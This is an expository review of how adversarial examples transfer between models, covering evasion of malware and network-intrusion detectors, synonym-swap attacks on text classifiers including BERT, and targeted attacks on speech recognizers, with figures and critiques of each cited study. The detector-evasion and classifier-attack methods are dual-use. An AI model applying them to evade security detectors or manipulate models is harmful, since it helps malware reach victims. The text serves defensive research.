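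The most surprising result is that, on the loan data, examples transferred from neural networks reduced the random forest's accuracy more than a direct attack did. CAA run on the forest itself left it with 27.5% accuracy, while examples made on VIME and RLN left it with 6.5% and 7.8%. A direct attacker could have used the same examples, so the 27.5% must partly reflect a weak attack, assuming the transferred examples obeyed the rules, as CAA's successful examples do. CAPGD cannot run on trees, which leaves only MoEvA2's search with its 100 generations. Testers could therefore better estimate a tree model's robustness by including attacks made on neural networks.

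Attacks often transferred less well from tree models to neural networks than in the other direction. On the loan data, attacks from XGBoost left VIME with 50.7% accuracy, while those from VIME left XGBoost with 10.2%. On the intensive-care data, attacks from the random forest had no measurable effect on RLN. The shape of the trees' decision boundaries may be one reason, but the attack algorithms also differed. MoEvA2 is designed to keep changes small, so its examples may stop close to the boundary, whereas CAPGD is designed to maximize the loss. Since only MoEvA2 runs on trees, this experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the algorithm.

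For foundation models, the context also matters. One test gave the surrogate and target the same weights but varied the labelled rows in the surrogate's context. With the same context as the target, which amounts to a white-box attack, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on the loan data was 9.2%. It rose to 32.6% when the attacker drew her own 10,000 rows from the same training data, and to 46.0% when she had only a tenth of the target's context. The paper's text says the attack on the loan data worked better with newly drawn rows than with the exact context, which contradicts these figures. On the intensive-care data, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy ranged only from 30.8% to 36.9%. So a model with public weights may be easy or fairly hard to attack by transfer, depending on the data and on how well its owner protects the context.

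### A surrogate fitted to the target's probabilities

All the surrogates in that comparison were trained without the target's outputs. Nassiri instead trained a separate neural surrogate for each target, using the target's output probabilities on unaltered records. This requires queries but no access to gradients, so it also works when the target is XGBoost. The other targets were TabICL and TabPFN-2.5, a later version of TabPFN. The study used two network-traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, and ran a PGD attack with momentum on each surrogate.

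Unlike most transfer studies, the experiment includes a control that measures how often random noise of the same maximum size changes the target's answer at each perturbation budget. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack fooled XGBoost 38.5 percentage points more often than noise did at a budget of 0.30. On N-BaIoT, the largest difference for XGBoost was 52.0 points, at a budget of 0.10. The attack direction computed from a neural surrogate therefore helped against a tree-based model, even though the trees have no useful gradient.

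The noise control matters most for TabICL on CIC-IDS2017. At a budget of 0.05, the attack beat noise by 35.1 points, but at 0.50 the difference was 0.6 points. The attack's success rate was high at the larger budget because almost any change of that size made TabICL misclassify inputs, and without the control this would have looked like strong transfer.

The surrogates agreed with their targets on about 98% to 99% of unaltered records, which Nassiri and co-authors take as evidence of a good match. But this agreement is weak evidence that the models' decision boundaries lie close together, which a transfer attack depends on. All the targets were extremely accurate on these datasets, and any two models that accurate will agree on nearly every ordinary record.

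The study cannot show how restrictions affect transfer because it does not test a restricted version of the attack. The attack is allowed to change every feature within its observed range, without keeping whole numbers whole or preserving relations between features. The evasion rate covers all records that the target originally classified correctly, and the study does not separately count those that fooled the surrogate, so $s$ and $t$ remain unknown.

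Adding the missing rules would not necessarily lower the reported rates. The rules could not help the best possible attacker, but they might help this attack by keeping it away from directions in which the surrogate and the target differ by chance. An equality rule can do this for two linear models.

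## Programs and text, where changes must preserve function or meaning

Simonetto and colleagues could write the rules for a loan application as formulas and check any altered application against them. But researchers cannot use a formula to check whether an altered program still does its job or a reworded sentence still means the same thing. For programs, the question is undecidable in general, so researchers rely on tests or on edits they have reason to think preserve the program's function.

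An attack on a program or a text can fail because no suitable edit exists (which lowers $v$), because the edited version doesn't fool the surrogate (which lowers $s$), or because it fools the surrogate but not the target (which lowers $t$).

### From a feature vector to a working program

Many Android malware detectors represent an app as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Different apps can have the same list, and, as with traffic records, many lists don't correspond to anything real. An attacker who has found a list that fools the detector still has to find a program that produces it.

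Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, identify four kinds of constraint on a real edit. The table gives an example of each.

| Constraint | Program | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker can add code but not remove any | The attacker can replace a word only with a listed synonym |
| Preserved function or meaning | The program passes the same tests as before | A reader would give the text the same label |
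| Plausibility | An analyst notices nothing odd | The sentence reads naturally |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Removing unused code doesn't undo the change | Correcting the spelling doesn't undo the change |

Let $z$ be the original program, $x = \varphi(z)$ its feature vector, and $\delta$ the change the attacker wants. The edit $T$ that she can actually make gives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

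The vector $\eta$ contains the side-effect features, which change only because the edited program must satisfy the constraints. For example, a call to a system function needs valid parameters and supporting code, which have features of their own.

Side effects can prevent an attack from transferring. Suppose an attacker wants to add feature A, which lowers the surrogate's malware score by 2. Working code for A also adds feature B, which raises the score by 0.5, and feature C, which lowers it by 0.3. The surrogate's score falls by 1.8, which is enough to evade detection if it started at 1.5. But if the target gives A, B and C weights of −1.5, 1.2 and 0.6, its score rises by 0.3. Feature A lowers both models' scores, so the attack would have transferred if the attacker could have added A alone.

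Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help or harm an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary. No real program can do better than the best vector the feature rules allow, because real programs must satisfy those rules and others too. Pierazzi and colleagues use this to prove that an attack with a real program can exist only if an attack on the feature vector exists under the same feature rules. They also prove that a feature-space attack is enough if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with a valid edit. This condition is realistic for images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately, but rarely for programs. An attack can still succeed without meeting it, because the attacker needs only one vector that fools the model and belongs to a working program.

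Researchers tested white-box attacks on DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, and on a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features. Every altered app that their software built without an error fooled the detector it targeted. The table shows the share of apps for which these builds succeeded.

| Detector | Attack stops just past the boundary | Attack goes well past it |
|---|---|---|
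| DREBIN | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Hardened version | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The researchers attribute these errors to bugs in a program-analysis tool, so the failures don't show that the apps had no valid edit. But attacks that go further past the boundary need more changes, and each change could break something. Going further usually helps an attack transfer, so here the attacker would probably gain in $t$ and lose in $v$. The study did not measure transfer, so the net effect is unknown. It also tested function only by installing and starting each app in an emulator.

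The hardened detector made the attacker change more features, but the number of changed features was a poor measure of her effort. One piece of code can change many features at once, so limiting that number may restrict an attacker less than it appears to.

### More training data, opposite results

MalConv is a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes rather than from hand-made features. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, compared three versions trained on different amounts of data. They took 400 malicious files that each version had correctly detected and added bytes that have no effect when the program runs. The table shows how often files with the largest additions, 10,000 bytes, evaded detection.

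| Training files | Bytes copied from harmless programs | Bytes chosen with one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,600 | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 (EMBER, a public dataset) | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 1% | 71% |

Random bytes never worked. Against the smallest model, copied bytes worked better than the gradient attack, which almost always failed. Neither result held for the largest model, so testing only the smallest would have been misleading. The smallest model had overfitted its training data, and its accuracy on a large test set was 73%, compared with 89% for the model trained on the most data. The researchers think a single gradient from such an overfitted model gives too little information to choose thousands of bytes at once, and they expect that recalculating it after each change would help. The gradient attack's 1% success rate may therefore reflect the attack's weakness more than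 the model's robustness.

All the additions were valid, so the failures in the table lowered $s$. The experiment left out files that had no valid edit of this kind. MalConv reads only the first two megabytes of a file, and 13% of a random sample of malicious files were already larger than that, so nothing added to them could affect the result.

The researchers also tried changing only the unused space inside each file. This limited the number of bytes they could alter, and success peaked at 15% on the EMBER model and 28% on the largest model. But the attack was more effective per byte than adding bytes. Changing about 1,000 bytes of unused space fooled the largest model 27% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for adding the same number.

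Adversarial examples almost never transferred between the EMBER model and the largest model. The researchers tested both kinds of edit in both directions, and at most two of 400 examples fooled the target. If all 400 had fooled the surrogate, the transfer rate would be at most 0.5%. If the 400 includes attempts that failed on the surrogate, the success rates above imply that between 60 and 284 examples fooled it at the strongest settings, depending on the attack, and that at most 0.7% to 3.3% of those also fooled the target.

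This is a surprisingly low rate for two networks with the same design, possibly because each network learns its own numerical representation of the 256 byte values. The attack takes a step in the surrogate's representation and then picks the closest actual byte, which may be a poor choice in the target's representation. Suciu, Coull and Johns tested only single-step attacks and left stronger ones to later work, so the result does not rule out edits that fool both networks.

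### Transfer between three Windows detectors

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, rewrote malicious Windows files in ways designed to preserve their function. They aimed the changes at one detector at a time and tested the modified files on all three. The detectors were MalConv, EMBER-RF (a random forest that uses statistics about a file's contents) and ssdeep (which is not trained and compares a file's fingerprint with stored ones). The table shows the share of malicious files that each detected before and after the changes.

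| Changes aimed at | Files | MalConv | EMBER-RF | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 2,765 | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| EMBER-RF | 1,148 | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 1,889 | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

In every row, the detector under attack had the largest drop, and no other detector dropped by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers conclude that examples made for one detector are generally less effective against others.

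The first row is the best evidence for low transfer between learned models. MalConv's detection rate fell by 41.9 points and EMBER-RF's by only 3.3, or 8% as much. The second row is weaker evidence about transfer because even the direct attack on EMBER-RF lowered its detection rate by only 14 points, leaving few successful examples to transfer. None of these ratios is a conditional transfer rate, since the study did not count the files that fooled both detectors.

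The study started with 3,362 malicious files, so each row is missing between 18% and 66% of them. Some exceeded the software's size limit, some could not be analysed, and others timed out, so the missing files can't all be assumed to lack a valid edit.

The transfer rate also seems to have depended on which files remained. The researchers separately examined 606 malicious files that the software had processed for all three detectors. On these, the changes aimed at MalConv lowered EMBER-RF's detection rate from 72.8% to 61.9%, almost as much as the changes aimed at EMBER-RF itself, which lowered it to 61.1%. The software counted a file as processed once the file evaded the detector or no edits were left to try, so this smaller set probably contains a larger share of files that were close to EMBER-RF's decision boundary from the start.

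MalConv's unchanged 84.3% is also suspect. On the 606 files, the changes aimed at EMBER-RF raised MalConv's detection rate from 75.7% to 89.3%, a gain of 82 files. If both results are right, MalConv must have lost exactly 82 detections among the other files, and its errors on harmless files must also have cancelled out exactly. A mistake in one of the tables is more likely.

The ssdeep results measure something different from the rest. The ssdeep database contained the fingerprints of the original test files, so ssdeep was certain to recognize them before the attack. The attack then tested whether each altered file still resembled its own original. The researchers also used a different family of edits against ssdeep. Even so, combining unlike detectors helped. On the common set, a majority vote of the three detected 76.4% of the files altered to evade MalConv, while MalConv alone detected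 39.8%.

### The same edits against seven Android detectors

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found much more transfer between Android detectors. They tested seven detectors with three different feature sets, always training the surrogate and the target on different apps. Every attack used the same set of edits, which add harmless code to an app without changing its behaviour.

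The middle column of the table shows how often apps altered to fool the surrogate also fooled the target. The last column shows how often an attacker succeeded by adapting each app to the target, using up to 20 of the target's "malicious" or "benign" outputs.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Same altered apps | Apps adapted to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
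| Training period | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| All of these | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| Average over all 1,764 combinations | 43.3% | 78.8% |

The last column helps to separate the causes of failure, although it does not measure transfer alone. Even when only the training apps differed, the adapted attack succeeded 37 percentage points more often than the unadapted one. For at least that share of the malware, valid edits existed that would have fooled the target, but the attack on the surrogate did not find them. A lack of valid edits therefore cannot explain most of the failures. It is unclear from the paper whether the middle column includes apps that never fooled the surrogate. If it does, the transfer rate among apps that did fool the surrogate is higher than the figures shown.

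Changing the feature set hides information from the attacker and also changes the effect of each edit. Of the available edits, 4,804 change at least one feature in the largest set (11,912 features), but only 1,739 do so in the smallest (379 features). An edit that was decisive on the surrogate may therefore have no effect on a target that uses the smallest set.

Android detectors may also share more weaknesses because their features are so simple. Salman and colleagues note that earlier reports of successful transfer between malware detectors came from highly restricted feature spaces, such as yes-or-no features that an attacker can add but not remove. If they are right, restricted feature spaces coincided with more transfer, though the detectors and the data also differed.

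Success rates also depend on the test apps. McFadden and colleagues used malware from the year after the target's training period, and the adapted attack succeeded on about 79% of it. The attack succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the training year itself and 95.4% of malware from three years later, presumably because the detectors had become outdated. When the researchers required four antivirus engines, instead of two, to agree that an app was malware, success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. Differences this large make it risky to compare percentages between malware studies.

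Comparing them with attacks that never produce a program is riskier still. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) altered 30 numbers that summarize a Windows file, such as its size and its number of sections, as if each could change independently. Their best attack raised a random forest's error rate from 11.8% to 52.9% on a test set in which about half of the files were harmless. Nobody knows how many of the altered vectors could belong to working malware.

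The paper's "transferability score", the target's error rate divided by the surrogate's, peaks at about 0.8. The paper states that the surrogate's error rate rises with the perturbation budget, but dividing each published target error rate by its score gives a surrogate error rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. The score therefore seems to be the target's error rate multiplied by a constant, so it adds no information about transfer.

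### Few words to choose from, and no half steps

Text classifiers convert words into vectors, and a gradient can show which way to move a word's vector to increase the model's error. But the point a short distance in that direction usually doesn't correspond to a word. The attacker has to substitute an actual word, and if the meaning must stay the same, one of a few synonyms. The vectors of the original word and its substitute fix the size and direction of each change.

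Suppose a sentence has three words with two acceptable synonyms each. Each of these words has three options, including leaving it unchanged, so the attacker can choose from 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 altered sentences. A stricter test of meaning can remove most of them. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report that using a language model to check whether each synonym fits its context would remove 65% of candidates on average. In this example, that would leave about two of the six synonyms, enough for at most three altered sentences.

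With so few options, small disagreements between models matter. Suppose two sentiment classifiers each give a review a score of 1.0 and label reviews negative below zero. Three synonym swaps are available.

| Swap | Surrogate's score falls by | Target's score falls by |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first two swaps together lower the surrogate's score by 1.1 and fool it, but they lower the target's by only 0.8, which is not enough to fool it. This is a failure of transfer, since the first and third swaps would have fooled the target. If the first swap did not fit the context, the other two would lower the surrogate's score by only 0.6, and no search could succeed.

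### Transfer between 63 text classifiers

Yuan and colleagues tested 63 models that differed in design, size, word vectors and how they split text. The table below shows results for PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary, on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. In the table, BERT means three related models pretrained on large amounts of text.

| Surrogate | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT |
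|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45% | 39% | 35% | 19% |
| BiLSTM | 39% | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| CNN | 34% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| BERT | 36% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

The researchers tested only examples that had fooled the surrogate, so these figures are close to conditional transfer rates, though they may include some texts that the target would have misclassified anyway. Even between models of the same type, fewer than half of the examples transferred.

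In a separate test on representative models, PWWS fooled an LSTM 64.1% of the time but BERT only 33.2%. Multiplying these rates by the transfer rates gives an end-to-end evasion rate of about 12% in either direction, because examples made on the LSTM fool it more often but transfer less often than those made on BERT. The figures come from slightly different sets of models, so the match is only approximate.

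BERT resisted PWWS partly because of how PWWS searched for edits. A genetic algorithm that also used dictionary synonyms fooled BERT 65.5% of the time, so PWWS missed valid edits that would have worked for about a third of the texts. The 34.5% of texts on which the genetic algorithm failed may have had no successful edit, or the algorithm may have missed it too.

Transfer fell most when the surrogate and target split text into different units. With the PWWS attack on AG News, this difference lowered transfer by 28.6 percentage points compared with a surrogate that differed from the target only in its random starting weights. A different architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, different word vectors by 8.5 and a different size by 6.6. With the genetic algorithm, the order was the same but the drops were only 1.3 to 3.0 points, so the effect of model differences depends heavily on the attack.

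Pierazzi and colleagues list synonym attacks as having no side effects, because replacing a word changes only that word's vector. This holds for a model that takes whole words as input. But a model that splits words into fragments may receive three new fragments in place of one, and a model that takes letters as input receives a different string. The same swap therefore changes each model's input differently, which may be why the units of text mattered so much.

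Adding a phrase is less restrictive than replacing words one by one. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that phrases generated to fool an LSTM on movie reviews reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. The same kind of attack also transferred to an LSTM trained on a different set of reviews, reducing its accuracy by 18% to 34%. These figures are the target's total loss of accuracy, so we cannot use them to separate $s$ from $t$.

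Synonym swaps can transfer far better than they do in the table. Yuan and colleagues used six models together to find general replacement rules, such as changing "average" to "mediocre" in positive movie reviews, and applied them without querying the target model. On AG News, the rules fooled the 63 models 69.0% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as PWWS did by attacking each model directly. On movie reviews, they succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 92.0% for PWWS. The 63 models may include the six used to find the rules, but this could account for only a small part of the result. As with universal perturbations on network traffic, the rules may do well partly because the attack keeps changing words up to a fixed limit instead of stopping once one model is fooled.

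Much of this shared weakness comes from the training data. The researchers also made rules without a model by counting how often each word occurs with each label. These rules fooled the models 39.6% of the time on AG News and 79.0% on movie reviews. If "excruciating" appears only in negative reviews and its synonym "harrowing" mostly in positive ones, many classifiers will learn the difference, whatever their design.

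Some of these successes do not clearly preserve meaning. In the paper's examples of texts that fooled all 63 models, "President Bush" becomes "Chairman Bush", and the company Nortel Networks becomes "Nortel Web". The dictionary lists these words as synonyms, but a careful reader would reject both changes. The main experiments did not use the language-model check that would have removed 65% of the candidates, so they probably overstate $v$. They also do not show whether swaps that pass the check would transfer more or less often.

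## Poor transfer in speech recognition and in internal representations

Attacks can transfer poorly between models even when the attacker can change every feature. An audio recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second, and an attacker can change every one of them slightly and still have a recording. Yet attacks that make one speech recognizer output a chosen sentence have often failed completely on another. Attacks on a network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, give the attacker even more freedom, and these also transfer poorly.

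### Targeted attacks on speech recognizers

A typical recognizer cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame, a fixed signal-processing step computes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short summary of the sound that emphasizes what matters to human hearing. A neural network then estimates the probability of each possible character in each frame, and a decoder merges the results, so that "hheellllo" becomes "hello". The network is often recurrent, meaning its output for one frame also depends on earlier frames.

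Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on voice systems, tested transfer in conditions that should have favoured it. They trained nine copies of Mozilla's DeepSpeech recognizer, changing only the random seed. (The review cites version 0.4.1, though later papers call the model DeepSpeech2.) They chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them to make one copy output one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial examples, some with little audible noise and some with more noise and higher confidence. None made another copy output the target phrase, and the phrase did not appear among the other copies' ten most probable transcriptions.

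The researchers then trained nine more copies that also shared the same seed, and again nothing transferred. They attribute this to small random differences in how graphics processors run the training, which give even identically configured models different decision boundaries. None of about 240,000 examples from a PGD attack transferred either. The first attack tends to stop at the decision boundary, but PGD continues past it, so stopping too early can't be the whole explanation. The totals overstate the independent evidence, because the 17,243 examples come from at most 1,078 pairs of recording and phrase. Still, a transfer rate of even a few percent would almost certainly have produced some successes.

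The attacker's goal is much more demanding in speech recognition than in most image experiments. If the target phrase is "transfer money to my account", the attack transfers only if the second recognizer outputs all 28 characters, including spaces, in the right order. If each character transferred independently with a probability of 90%, the whole phrase would transfer only about 5% of the time. Real recognizers don't treat characters independently, but the example shows how small disagreements between models can make an attack with a long target almost certain to fail.

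Abdullah and colleagues also tried easier targets. They replaced the command with the transcription that the surrogate ranked second most likely, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". These attacks transferred 6.5% of the time with low distortion and 40% with high distortion. For the third most likely transcription, the rates were 3% and 31%. The attacker could alter the waveform just as freely in every case, so the rise from zero to as much as 40% came from choosing a target sentence closer to the original.

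### Which parts of a recognizer hinder transfer

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the causes of poor transfer by changing one part of the recognizer at a time. With DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They attribute this to the complexity of the model and its training data, so they built a much smaller recognizer, with about 250,000 weights, for recordings of the spoken numbers one to nine.

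Researchers trained five copies of a speech recognition model with identical settings. They altered recordings of each number to make a copy (the surrogate) transcribe them as each of the other numbers, and kept only examples that the surrogate transcribed as intended with a confidence above 0.99. The table shows how often another copy gave the same output.

| Version of the small recognizer | Targeted transfer |
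|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Learned layers in place of the MFCC step | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording in place of characters | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |
| Images of handwritten numbers in place of recordings | 19% |

Nearly every example transferred when the recognizer had to output only one label, but almost none did when it had to output several words. The attack penalized large changes but set no perturbation budget beyond the legal range of the waveform, so 4% is a low transfer rate for such a loosely constrained attack.

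Each version is a newly trained model, and changing the output also changes what the network learns, so the table does not perfectly isolate the effect of the goal. The image result has little bearing on image classifiers in general, because the researchers arranged the pixels in a single line and passed them through a step designed for sound.

The same changes made no difference to DeepSpeech, possibly because a large recognizer has several obstacles to transfer at once. If each one is enough to stop an attack, removing only one would have no visible effect.

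### Weak perturbations as another explanation

In *SoK*, a separate review with a similar title, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject the conclusion that speech recognition is inherently resistant to transfer. They report that a gradient-based attack transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial Bing recognizer without any knowledge of the target's design or training data. They think the earlier examples failed because they contained only weak features of the target phrase. On this view, transfer depends more on how robustly the perturbation carries the phrase than on how similar the two models are.

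The two reviews conflict less than they appear to, because a successful demonstration is compatible with a very low average success rate. An attacker could mix in a recording of someone speaking the command, and almost any recognizer would transcribe it, but a human listener would hear it too. The reviews disagree about how clearly a perturbation can carry the phrase before people notice it. The better transfer of high-distortion examples supports Chen and colleagues. But the surrogate was also confident about the PGD examples that failed, so high confidence on one recognizer does not guarantee that a recording contains features that others will recognize.

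*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) still describes poor transfer as the usual result of crafting examples on a single model.

### Wrong words and chosen words

An untargeted attack on a recognizer only has to make the transcript wrong. Researchers measure this with the word error rate, which is the number of replaced, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "open the front door" and the recognizer outputs "open a door", one word is replaced and one is missing, so the rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recognizer inserts many extra words. For a targeted attack, researchers compare the output with the attacker's sentence, so a low error rate means the attack worked.

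Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech 2 and a newer transformer model called Espresso, and scored the altered recordings against both the attacker's sentence and the true transcript. Each attack worked on the model it was made for, with an error rate of 4% to 5% against the attacker's sentence. When they tested each model on the recordings made for the other, that rate was about 100%, so the targeted attacks failed completely. But those recordings still raised the error rate against the true transcript from 10.9% to 81.2% on DeepSpeech 2 and from 4.4% to 17.9% on Espresso.

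The attack made on Espresso was therefore very effective against DeepSpeech 2 as an untargeted attack. However, attacking Espresso had required large perturbations, and the researchers point out that the size of these perturbations could explain the damage. A comparison with ordinary noise of the same size would show how much of the 81.2% was due to transfer.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, used a separate attack for each goal. Some of their models are versions of Wav2Vec2, which learns first from unlabelled speech (self-supervised pretraining) and then from transcribed speech (fine-tuning). Without an attack, the target models' word error rates were between 3% and 6%.

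| Surrogate and target | Untargeted: error against true transcript | Targeted: error against attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer to LSTM | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM to transformer | 34% | 108% |
| LSTM to a larger model that contains it | 121% | 86% |
| Wav2Vec2 base to large | 46% | 91% |
| Wav2Vec2 large to base | 37% | 63% |
| Wav2Vec2 base to base, fine-tuned on less speech | 80% | 48% |
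| The same two base models, reversed | 84% | 61% |

In the third row, the two models share an encoder, the part that converts sound into an internal representation. The untargeted attack ruined the target's transcripts, but the targeted attack, which tries to produce a particular sentence, still mostly failed. Sharing a large part of the network is evidently not always enough for a targeted attack to transfer. The two attacks used different amounts of noise, so their columns can be compared only broadly.

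### Recognizers with shared pretraining

The Wav2Vec2 results suggested that pretraining helps targeted attacks transfer. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) tested this with 85 recordings and 12 target models. They optimized each perturbation against two pretrained surrogates together and used a third to choose the best version. On average, the speech had about 1,000 times the power of the added noise.

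| Target models | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on speech from the same source as the surrogates' | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other or additional collections | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

Targeted success here is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence. A score of 50% means that roughly half of the words were right, not that half of the recordings produced the whole sentence. The 2020 review counted only complete phrases, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. The last row again shows that success depends heavily on the goal, since the same recordings almost never produced the attacker's words on these four models but caused errors in most of the transcript.

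Unlike earlier attacks, this one also used a fixed perturbation budget and kept dropout on. The standard attack on speech keeps reducing the budget after each success. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the surrogate, which makes it harder for the attack to exploit one network's quirks. The researchers found that both choices greatly improved transfer.

One experiment included versions of Wav2Vec2 trained without pretraining, to isolate its effect. Attacks were scored by the percentage of characters that matched the intended transcription. Two unrelated sentences match on about 15% to 20% of characters, so only scores above 20% indicate partial success. Attacks from fully fine-tuned surrogates scored 25% to 47% on separately pretrained target models but only 7% to 11% on target models without pretraining. Attacks from surrogates without pretraining scored 2% to 4% on pretrained target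 models and about 19% to 23% on other models without pretraining.

The models without pretraining were also less accurate, which could have affected the result. To control for this, the researchers included pretrained models that they had fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of speech, which were about as inaccurate or worse. Attacks from the large pretrained models still scored 37% to 43% against these models, but attacks in the other direction scored only 3% to 13%. The evidence that pretraining makes a model a vulnerable target is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a model a good surrogate. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining leads different models to learn overlapping features, and that targeted attacks on speech need a lot of overlap.

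Untargeted attacks are especially effective when the models share a starting point. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied organizations that download a public speech recognizer, fine-tune it on their own data and keep the result private. It tested four public models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Attacks crafted on the public models raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. This increase was about two thirds as large as the one on the public models, where the average rose from 24.5% to 136%.

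This shows that keeping a fine-tuned model private gives little protection from this kind of attack. It does not contradict the failures with DeepSpeech, because the attacker had the model the target was fine-tuned from and did not need to produce any particular sentence.

Nafez and colleagues blocked much of the transfer by fine-tuning on adversarial examples made for the public model. Across three models in Polish and Portuguese, this reduced the average error rate under attack from 91% to 23%. But the rate was 57% when the attacker used knowledge of the defence to fine-tune her own surrogate. Attacks can therefore transfer poorly from one surrogate but much better from another. The group's full method, which trains against a wider range of perturbations, reduced the 57% to 43%.

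### Attacks on hidden activations

An attack can also depend on how one network represents its input. Olivier and Raj altered recordings to move a pretrained Wav2Vec2 base encoder's internal representation as far as possible from the original. With fairly loud noise, the error rates of two recognizers fine-tuned from that encoder rose to 82% and 96%. The error rate of the larger Wav2Vec2, which has its own encoder, reached only 10%.

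Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compare attacks that change the input with attacks that change the activations directly. They argue that models share an input space but have no common coordinate system for their activations. A given pixel represents the same thing in every image classifier, but the hundredth activation in one network may be unrelated to the hundredth in another.

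Their mathematical model treats a network as a function $\phi$ that turns an input $x$ into activations, followed by weights $w$ that turn the activations into a score, $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give every input the same score:

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

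Any altered input that fools one network must therefore fool the other. But if the attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ to the activations of both, the first network's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, and these changes can be very different.

Suppose the first network has activations (2, 3) and weights (2, −1), so its score is 1. The second stores the same numbers in reverse order, with activations (3, 2) and weights (−1, 2), so its score is also 1. An attacker subtracts 1 from the first activation in each network. The first network's score drops to −1, but the second's rises to 2. If the attacker instead changes the input so that the first network's activations become (1, 3), the second's become (3, 1), and both scores drop to −1.

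If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to raise the second network's score as to lower it. With $H$ activations, the average size of the effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the effect on the first, or 3.5% for 512 activations.

The researchers then trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. All reached about 95% accuracy. Using 20 images from one class, they searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all 20 to another chosen class. They applied it to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, with L-infinity budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. They used one, three, five or seven networks at once as surrogates.

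Pixel perturbations succeeded about as often on other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less often. Activation perturbations worked on the surrogates but transferred little or not at all, except at layer 1, where they occasionally transferred to some extent. This may be because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much so close to the input. Larger perturbation budgets strengthened the attack on the surrogates, but neither larger budgets nor additional surrogates improved transfer.

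The input budgets may have made transfer too easy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about eight times the 8/255 common in other CIFAR-10 experiments, and the largest allows any image. The perturbation could then contain a visible picture of the chosen class, which any accurate classifier should recognize. The same numerical budget also allows a different relative change at each layer, because activations vary in scale.

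The contrast is still informative, since the activation attacks worked on their surrogates and failed elsewhere even with large perturbation budgets. But the image experiment does not prove that mismatched coordinates are the only cause, because two trained networks can differ by more than a rotation. A direct test would be to learn a mapping from one network's activations to the other's, translate the perturbation, and check whether it transfers. Gupta and colleagues have related evidence from language models, where attacks on internal representations transferred well between fine-tuned versions of one model but rarely between independently developed models.

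### Other causes of low transfer in restricted domains

These experiments show that transfer can be poor even when the features are unrestricted. Restrictions can still cause poor transfer, as they do in some of the linear examples. A low transfer rate for programs, text or network records could therefore come from the domain's rules, a demanding goal, coordinates the models don't share, or a combination of these.

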